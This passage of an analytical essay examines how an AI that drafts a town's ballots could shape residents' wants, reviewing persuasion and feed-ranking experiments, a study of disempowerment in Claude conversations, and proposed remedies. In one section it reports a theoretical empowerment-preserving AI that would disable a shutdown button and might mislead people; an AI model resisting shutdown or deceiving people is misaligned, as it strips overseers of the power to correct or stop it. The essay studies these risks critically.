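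A researcher who compared only towns with a campaign would wrongly conclude that the system had no influence on what people want. The researcher could make the same mistake if several AI systems serve a town and all favour 60, because switching one off would make no difference. An experiment that removes a single influence can therefore prove that it mattered, but finding no effect is much weaker evidence that it did not.

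Lukes also distinguished affecting people from controlling them. If the system's ballots irritated residents so much that they came to want 30, the system would have changed their wants, but it would have controlled them only if it had intended that change.

### Where Lukes looked for evidence

Lukes's best example was Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago, which supplied both a counterfactual and a mechanism. He conceded that this case was unusually easy, because hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not be poisoned. It is much less obvious whether a town would want 40 or 60, so the whole argument would have to depend on the comparison between towns.

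Another source of evidence is what people do when control relaxes. Gramsci noticed that a group may profess one view of the world in ordinary times and act on another when it acts independently. His example was the Church's enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its followers. Lukes added the Czechs in 1968, when a reforming Communist government loosened censorship and people began to say in public what they had kept to themselves. The Czech case is better evidence, because the French revolutionaries put their own pressure on believers, which may have caused some of the Church's losses.

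Control seldom relaxes that dramatically, so Lukes also considered how people behave in normal times when they see a way out of a low position. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes in India could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rituals of the Brahmins, the highest caste. This was forbidden in theory but seems to have been common, which is evidence against the view of many outsiders that the caste system reflected a genuine consensus about values.

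Lukes argued that people who tried to rise within the caste system were not simply accepting it, as one might think. Caste is supposed to be hereditary and unchangeable, so they were acting against what they professed. He found the behaviour of the Untouchables, the people at the bottom, more telling. At various times they converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered some hope of escape. He thought that evidence of this kind could support a counterfactual, but never conclusively.

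### If there was never a time without it

All this evidence depends on some alternative to the power in question. East Chicago had several steel companies, older Czechs remembered life before Communist rule, and the Untouchables knew of other religions. There might be no such evidence if the system ran every town and had done so for as long as anyone could remember.

Comparing towns could then show only the effects of differences in what the system does. Periods without it would be hard to interpret. If the system stopped, residents might want it back because the streets were flooding, which would be little evidence of whether 60 suited them. They might also carry on as before because they had never learned to do anything else.

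Of the possible sources of evidence, ways out of the system are the most likely to remain, because they can be small. Residents might vote for 59 but pay a neighbour to mend their steps by hand, or pass notes to friends instead of using the system's channels. This gap between votes and behaviour would be a reason to doubt the votes. But people take a way out only if they notice it, and the system supplies most of what they know, so it would prove very little if nobody looked for one.

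Evidence about the town is therefore easiest to collect early. A researcher could record what residents want before the system arrives, and also follow a similar town that adopts it ten years later. This would allow a comparison that nobody could reconstruct afterwards.

### Four tests for an AI that writes the options

Lukes's sources of evidence suggest several tests for an AI.

| Test | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
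|---|---|---|
| Serve similar groups different menus for years | That long exposure to a menu, and to its results, changes what people want | What they would want with no system at all |
| Withdraw the system for a time | That people wanted something else, if they quickly change course | Whether it had shaped their wants, if they do not |
| Vary the options at random | How far people's choices depend on the menu | Whether their wants have changed, unless everyone later chooses from the same full list |
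| Record the options it considered and left out | That it could have offered something else | Whether leaving them out changed anyone's wants |

The random test helps distinguish selection from shaping. Suppose that some towns, chosen by lot, vote for a share of either 20 or 60 percent, and the others vote for either 20 or 40. The first group chooses 60 and the second chooses 40, but this does not show whether their wants differ, because they had different options. A year later, every town may choose any share. If they all choose 40, the earlier ballots only restricted their choices. If the towns that lived with 60 choose 45 while the others choose 40, their wants have moved by five points, though the test cannot show how much of this came from the ballot and how much from living with the result.

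The test could also count against the critic. If both groups still chose 40 after ten years, she would have to give up the claim that menus like this change what residents want. So Dahl's complaint about claims that nobody could disprove would not apply to hers.

A record of the options that the system drafted and dropped, and of those that residents asked for, would help show how their wants were shaped. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives a reason to keep one. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future, which means facing it as one's own decision, and drifting into it through inertia or procedure. A person may be happy with a life she drifted into, so her happiness doesn't show how she came to have it. A record of past ballots would at least show a resident whether she ever had the chance to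 choose 40.

None of these tests works if the system runs it, so somebody else has to draw the lots, keep the records and question the residents. A superintelligence that knew which towns were in the experiment could also give them fairer menus than it gave other towns.

### Chatbots that argue

Researchers have already run some of these tests on far weaker systems. In their largest experiments, an AI tries to persuade people by making claims and giving reasons.

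In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran trials with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, nine minutes long on average, in which a model tried to persuade them. Compared with a control group, people moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

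The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. David Rand, one of the senior authors, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out.

Experiments on voters have found similar results. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Short conversations with the models changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the result applies to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

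A system that knew every resident personally might not be much more dangerous than these models, because such knowledge has helped very little so far. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found effects of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailored messages did no better than a single generic one. It also found no clear advantage in conversation, whereas in Hackenburg's British trials conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

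### When the AI has to wait for an opening

In all these experiments, people were paid to discuss politics with a machine, which few do otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot in more ordinary use. They built their own and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot given to one group quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

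This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The effect was small partly because the argument seldom came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. Velez and colleagues then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end the share had risen to 60 per cent. But those who received the argument changed their views only a little. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. Even they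 heard it in fewer than two conversations on average, however.

The home page matters most for the town. The researchers nearly doubled the share of people the argument reached by changing the menu of topics, although users could still talk about whatever they liked. The system decides what residents vote on and what they read beforehand, so it would not have to wait for them to mention the machines.

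### Programs that only select

A social media feed selects from posts that other people have written and gives no reasons of its own, so it resembles the system's ballots more closely than a chatbot does. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Some users had to switch feeds, and the others kept the one they already had.

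Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they gave more priority to issues like immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no detectable effect on their opinions.

The likely explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues infer that long-standing users had already followed such accounts and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. They acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

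This result suggests that testing the town's system by withdrawing it could be seriously misleading. A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it did not affect political opinions. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no such effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 American election.

The same experiment shows one way to record what a program leaves out. Several hundred users consented to a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds, so the researchers could compare what each person saw with what the other feed would have shown.

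Other teams have changed the ranking itself. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, raised or lowered the number of hostile and antidemocratic posts that 1,256 users of X saw over ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about 2 degrees on a scale of 100. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users over six months. The experiment narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on the same scale.

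Stray and colleagues found that six months of changed rankings had a small effect on people's feelings and no detectable effect on most of what the team measured, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political violence. The rankings changed only what people saw on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its ranking for everyone might have a larger effect.

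Writing assistants fall between selection and persuasion, because they suggest the next words and the writer can accept or ignore them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Assistants that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

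Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues studied 2,582 people in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), using subjects such as the death penalty. Participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The open conversation on basic income moved people about as far. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the assistant's suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments.

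The researchers' explanation is that people come to hold views they have written down themselves. This cannot be the complete explanation, because participants' views also shifted when they did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps repeatedly seeing the same side suggested made it seem normal.

### Did the changes last?

Persuasion by chatbots fades, but often not completely. In trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with the model GPT-4o remained a month later. In election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained after more than a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot portrayed social media favourably, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used AI conversations to reduce hostility between parties,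 but found that most of the effects did not persist.

All these figures come from people the AI had stopped trying to persuade. The town's system never stops, so it matters more there whether small effects add up. Weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no clear sign that they did, but eight weeks is a short time to look.

### Beliefs or wants?

Most of these studies measure support for a policy or a candidate, which depends on both what people believe and what they want. A resident who cares about safe streets may come to support 60 because the briefing persuades her that machines mend streets faster. This changes her belief about machines but not what she wants from the town. To find a change in her wants, a researcher could ask her over the years whether she would prefer people or machines if both did the job equally well, and see whether her answer changed.

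By this standard, models that persuade with factual claims probably work mostly on beliefs. The study of X comes closer to wants, since it covers which issues people think are most important. Party loyalty did not change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, looked for changed values directly. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using another version of Claude to sort them and checking a sample of its ratings against human ones. They counted someone as disempowered if the conversation had left them with a false picture of reality or value judgements that were not really their own, or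 had led them to act against their values.

Conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality made up 0.076 per cent of the total. Signs that such a distortion had actually happened, at any level of severity, appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs of actions against a person's own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. The team detected no case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements.

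The null result on values is weak evidence. The method relied on signs within a single conversation, such as regret at having taken the AI's advice. People whose values have changed have nothing to regret, so the more thorough the change, the less likely the method is to detect it. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably lower bounds. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what users would have wanted without Claude, which is the counterfactual Lukes asked for.

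The same study casts doubt on approval as a test. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The study also tested a model that scores possible replies and is meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The model sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Whether the town's residents were satisfied would therefore be a poor guide to whether the system had interfered with their judgement.

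### From chatbots to a superintelligence

The figures on persuasion give little basis for predicting how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The newest models in the British trials date from spring 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because their developer had trained them differently. A superintelligence's advantage might also be smaller than people fear, if there is a limit to how far any argument can move a person.

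The effect in the basic income experiment was small partly because users had protections that the residents lack. They picked the subject of conversation and had other sources of information. They also noticed that something was wrong. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when it seems biased. Someone who grew up with the system as her main source would have little to compare it with, and might never become suspicious.

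Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so auditors could catch it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time. This is a good check on a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, but it would work less well on ballots that never change and contain only true statements.

The findings that are more about people than about the machine probably carry over better to a superintelligence. The algorithm on X didn't need great intelligence to leave users with habits that outlasted it. If seven weeks of an ordinary feed can change whom people listen to, a system that had connected residents with one another since childhood would very likely have at least as much effect, whatever it intended.

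But no one in these experiments had to live in a different world as a result. The researchers changed arguments, suggestions and feeds for six months at most, among adults who had already formed their views. In the town, residents come to want 59 because they live with 60 year after year. The experiments neither support nor refute the example's assumed rate of change, and a trial that varied the machines' share itself would have to run for years to test it.

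## Could the system give this power up?

Suppose the residents do not want to wait years for a trial, so they ask the system to give up its power over them, and it agrees. It cannot do this just by writing no more ballots, because the share would stay at 60 and residents who have grown used to that would go on wanting it. Something has to replace the present arrangement, and each of the obvious replacements deals with a different part of the problem.

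### Tying its hands

One remedy is to make overruling impossible, as the clerk's switch does. This takes away the power the system holds in reserve, so residents no longer have to trust it to respect their votes.

A switch that guarantees the system will never overrule a vote does not change any result, because the system has never overruled one.

### Letting residents write the options

A right to add options does much more, because if residents can amend freely, the vote ends at 40 whatever the fallback is. In this example, a right to set the fallback would work just as well, because residents could set it at 40.

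Residents would need a way to choose the fallback without the system drafting the options for that choice too. Each of them could write a number on a slip of paper, and the town could use the median of the 903 numbers. With no list of options, no one could leave 40 off it. Residents would also gain nothing by lying. A resident who wants 30 can't lower a median above 30 by writing 0, because her slip already counts as one below it.

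This works because the shares lie on a single scale. Among lower taxes, a clinic and a library, preferences form a cycle with no middle option. If anyone may reopen the question after each vote, the voting never ends on its own, so whoever decides when to stop it also decides which option wins.

If the residents had been able to write their own ballots from the start, the town would not have spent ten years at 60, which could have prevented their drift towards it. Granting them that right afterwards cannot undo the drift.

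### Publishing what the ballot left out

If residents cannot write ballots, the system could at least tell them which of the omitted options it expected to win. A complete list of omissions would be useless, because a ballot offering 60 against 20 leaves out 99 other whole-number shares between 0 and 100. Telling residents in a single line that most of them would have preferred 40 to 60 might be enough to start a campaign, because people who had thought they were alone would learn that they were not.

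Disclosure works less well if the system treats each resident differently. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, makes this objection to personalised nudges. If an AI shows one person a warning about sugar and shows her neighbour nothing, they have no common experience to argue about in public. At the extreme, all they share is a notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest, which he thinks would be as pointless as the cookie banners on European websites. The town's residents all see the same ballot and can discuss it, but they could not easily compare 903 personal briefings. A rule that everyone gets the same briefing would help, though it would be less useful to people who need a different explanation.

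Even good disclosure gives people only a grievance. They still need some way to get 40 onto the ballot.

### Somewhere to complain

The town could set up a panel with the authority to order an omitted option onto the ballot. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a similar body on a much larger scale, a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would matter just as much in the town, because panel members who learned everything about the machines from the system's briefings would probably find its ballots reasonable. With their own staff and figures from elsewhere, they could ask why 40 is never on the ballot.

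An amendment corrects only one ballot, but a panel could also deal with the drafting rules, such as the rule that a settled question does not return. However, a panel that waits for complaints will hear none from people who have come to like 60. To address this, it would need to investigate without being asked. For example, it might have one district try 40 for several years, so that some residents knew what both were like.

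### An AI that aims at human power

Designers could also try to build a system whose goal is for people to have power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out the mathematics of this goal. Citing Lukes, they treat the ability to attain goals as a key aspect of power. Their AI considers everything people might want and estimates how much of it they could get, without trying to learn what they actually want.

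The measure begins with one person and one possible goal. Her capability, C, is the probability that she will reach the goal, reduced for any delay and allowing for her mistakes. Her power adds up these capabilities over all her possible goals:

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Squaring gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. The general formula allows other exponents above 1, but Heitzig and Potham give reasons for preferring 2. Power is measured in bits. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of power, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0.

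The total for a population gives more weight to people with little power. One bit of power is a choice between two certain outcomes. If four people each have one bit and one parameter is set to 2, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth losing theirs. The AI looks for actions that raise this total over time, but it does not pursue the highest total regardless of the consequences, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

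A longer menu of options lets people reach more goals, but it also gives them more chances to choose badly. Suppose a resident is choosing a use for an empty building, and she is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Sum of the squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
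| 2 | 91% | 1.65 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 56% | 2.78 | 1.47 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.84 | −0.25 |

The best menu has nine options, because with squares in the formula the best number is one less than the ratio, which here is ten. An AI with this aim would therefore not bury a question among 400 others. It would also have a reason to help people get better at choosing, since they could then use a longer menu.

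The formula determines how many options to offer but not which ones. It counts all possible goals equally, so for someone choosing alone, nine shares from 60 to 68 get the same score as nine from 36 to 44, even if she wants 40.

For the same reason, the measure does not detect whether somebody has shaped people's goals. One advantage is that this AI, unlike the recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated, gains nothing directly from changing what anyone wants. However, if its other actions moved the whole town from wanting 40 to wanting 60, its score would not fall as long as people could reach as many goals as before. Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant that learns people's actual goals and gives those more weight. In the first year, that variant's score would be lower if 40 were missing. After ten years, it would give 40 almost no weight, so leaving 40 out would barely lower the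 score.

Voting is also a problem for the measure, because one resident's slip among 903 hardly ever changes the result. If nine shares were equally likely to win whatever she wrote, the formula would give her about −3.2 bits of power over the question, but if the share were always 60, it would give her 0. Applied person by person, the measure could therefore rank a fixed result above a free vote. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure what groups can achieve together. This makes much more sense here, since residents who could jointly bring about any of the nine shares would have about 3.2 bits.

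Someone also has to decide what counts as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that the list of goals could be badly specified or manipulated, for instance by including many variations of some goals and few of others. If it contained fifty goals about street repairs and one about who writes the ballots, the AI would give the most weight to street repairs.

### Would it let people switch it off?

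In their simplified models, this AI would make binding commitments where it could, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. But it would commit to the policy it already considered best. In the town, it might publish its drafting rules and bind itself to them for the next ten years. This would make it predictable, but it wouldn't make the rules any fairer.

The system would usually let people pause it, but it would usually disable a button that would destroy it, since losing its help forever would reduce their power. In one numerical example, people have 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without. The system leaves the pause button working only if the chance that they will press it at each opportunity is below about one in eleven. So an AI built to protect human power might refuse to give up its own power because people had come to rely on it. Disabling the button in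 advance would not count as overruling them, because nobody would have pressed it yet.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, and also that the AI might mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them coordinate. They suggest penalising the AI for misleading people. To discourage dependence, designers could make the AI plan as if it might break down at any time. These results come from theory and small invented cases. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach with people, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in it.

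### An AI that asks questions

Koralus worries more about people's judgement than about the number of goals they can reach. He thinks that without AI, people may be unable to cope with increasingly complicated choices, but that if an AI frames all those choices, their lives will run on what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes agents that help people reason by raising questions instead of steering them towards an answer.

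His standard is "erotetic equilibrium" (erotetic means "about questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if a person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. Suppose a man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after thinking hard. A delivery app then displays a large sign showing what is most popular today. He orders that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he stopped to think. The app has removed no options, but it has moved him away from a choice that was more his own.

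Koralus wants people to respond to questions that come up. He does not expect them to question everything, which would paralyse them. His model for the AI is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but does not try to convert her to the tutor's own view. Tutor and student may both be in equilibrium and still disagree.

Before a vote, such an agent might ask a resident what share she would choose if she could write the ballot herself, or who decided that the alternative to 60 should be 20. These questions could weaken contentment that depends on never having thought of an alternative, but they would not change the ballot.

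The tutor still chooses the questions, which is a kind of agenda control. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide this choice. He argues that a change of mind belongs to the student wherever the question came from, as long as it helps her towards equilibrium. But an agent that often asked about the safety of the streets, and never about the satisfaction of mending them, could lead many residents to 60 without telling them anything false.

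He answers that the agent must do more than ask questions. It must itself be trying to find the truth, and its questions should come from communities of people doing the same. Users should control their own agents, keep their conversations private and be able to choose among competing products. These conditions matter at least as much as the questioning. If one superintelligence runs all 903 agents, all the residents have the same tutor.

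Equilibrium also tests whether someone would keep a want, not where it came from. A resident who has spent ten years at 60 may answer every question she can and still want 59. If her agent asks what she would want after ten years at 40, she may not know. More questions may therefore not reveal her real interests in Lukes's sense.

### What developers have said

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, which the company uses in training it. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when priorities conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. People should be able to correct the model's values and behaviour and, if necessary, stop it from acting. This goes beyond a promise not to overrule people, because overseers who can correct a model's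 behaviour can also correct how it drafts a ballot. But they would have to notice the problem, and the constitution's overseers may not be the people who vote.

Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. That is a reason not to override their judgement, but it doesn't settle what to do if an AI has already influenced that judgement.

Other parts of the constitution come closer to addressing options and beliefs. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes an instruction that Claude refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Whether this would cover a ballot without 40 depends on what makes power illegitimate. Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, refers to the constitution's commitment to building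 "an epistemic ecosystem of trust", which concerns how people form beliefs. He thinks the constitution avoids the question of what happens when this commitment conflicts with Claude's loyalty to Anthropic. Anthropic warns that training may not achieve what the constitution describes, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built to write ballots might be one of those.

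Human control of AI became a subject of public dispute in November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

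Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports for Newsweek that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by the report he was disputing. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

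Most of these statements are about who makes the decisions. By that standard, nothing is wrong in the town, because residents vote on every share. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply there, because drafting a ballot is a task an AI can complete from beginning to end, and drafting every ballot is a large part of governing. He also said that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. That could cover options and wants only if self-determination means more than having the final vote.

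A few remarks clearly describe more than overruling. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI might make decisions people "no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will have any idea what is happening. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Such systems would not need to overrule anyone, and over the years people might well come to value whatever the systems rewarded.

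OpenAI's Dean Ball describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Lukes wrote in 1974 that people may accept their place because they see no alternative, and Ball seems to describe something similar among the people building AI.

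On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could reduce the system's control over the agenda as well as its ability to overrule people, since a system that predicts voters less accurately cannot steer them as far. "Empowerment" is less reassuring without a definition, because on Heitzig and Potham's measure people can keep all their power while an AI changes what they want.

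Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, suggest support for a handover. Whether or not Williams is right, a company could keep a promise never to hand decisions to AI and still build the system.

### Does a remedy only move the power?

Someone has to design each of these remedies, deciding how many signatures an amendment needs, who advises the panel and which goals go into the formula. If the system does this, it is still setting the conditions under which people choose. If the residents do it, they need a procedure, which somebody also has to write. One might conclude that the remedies only move power and never reduce it.

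Claude's constitution is a real example of the problem. *Living constitutions* (2026) names the philosopher Amanda Askell as the constitution's primary author. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback on it. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for future models, so an AI already helps set the conditions for its successors.

The argument shows that no remedy removes all power, because someone will always have had some influence over how people choose. But some arrangements leave less power than others. When the system writes the only proposal and the fallback is 20, it can move the result by 40 points. If residents write numbers on slips instead, the power moves to whoever designs the procedure, who can decide whether to use the middle figure or the average. If everyone writes an honest number and the average is 43, that decision moves the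 result by only 3 points.

Koralus makes a related objection to Sunstein's argument that "choice architecture" is inevitable. Sunstein uses the term so broadly that it includes a sunny day and a full moon. Koralus replies that this is like calling urban planning inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew gradually without much of a plan. He adds that many choices come out much the same however they are presented, so whoever presents them has little influence.

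It matters more whether the system could take a remedy back. If it lets residents amend proposals but can withdraw that right whenever it likes, they still depend on its goodwill, which is what Pettit means by domination. To avoid this, residents would need to be able to change the rules without the system, and it could not have the power to change them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any such arrangement would last. He thinks the proposed alternatives to letting AI take charge are either worse or too unstable to survive, and the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, the remedies below would work only for a while, though some would give residents much more control than others during that time.

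| Remedy | Power to prevail in open decisions | Power over the agenda | Power over beliefs and wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making overruling impossible | Removes the power held in reserve | No change | No change |
| Letting residents add options and set the fallback | Lets residents initiate measures | Large reduction, unless preferences form a cycle | Can prevent drift but not undo it |
| Publishing what the system left out | No change | Small reduction unless residents can act on it | Some reduction, by showing alternatives |
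| An independent complaints panel | No change | Reduction, if it can order options onto the ballot | Reduction only if it investigates without complaints |
| Heitzig and Potham's objective | Usually permits a pause but not destruction | Limits the length of menus, not their content | Removes one motive for shaping wants but does not detect shaping |
| Koralus's questioning agents | No change | No change to the ballot | Reduction, if residents control their own agents |
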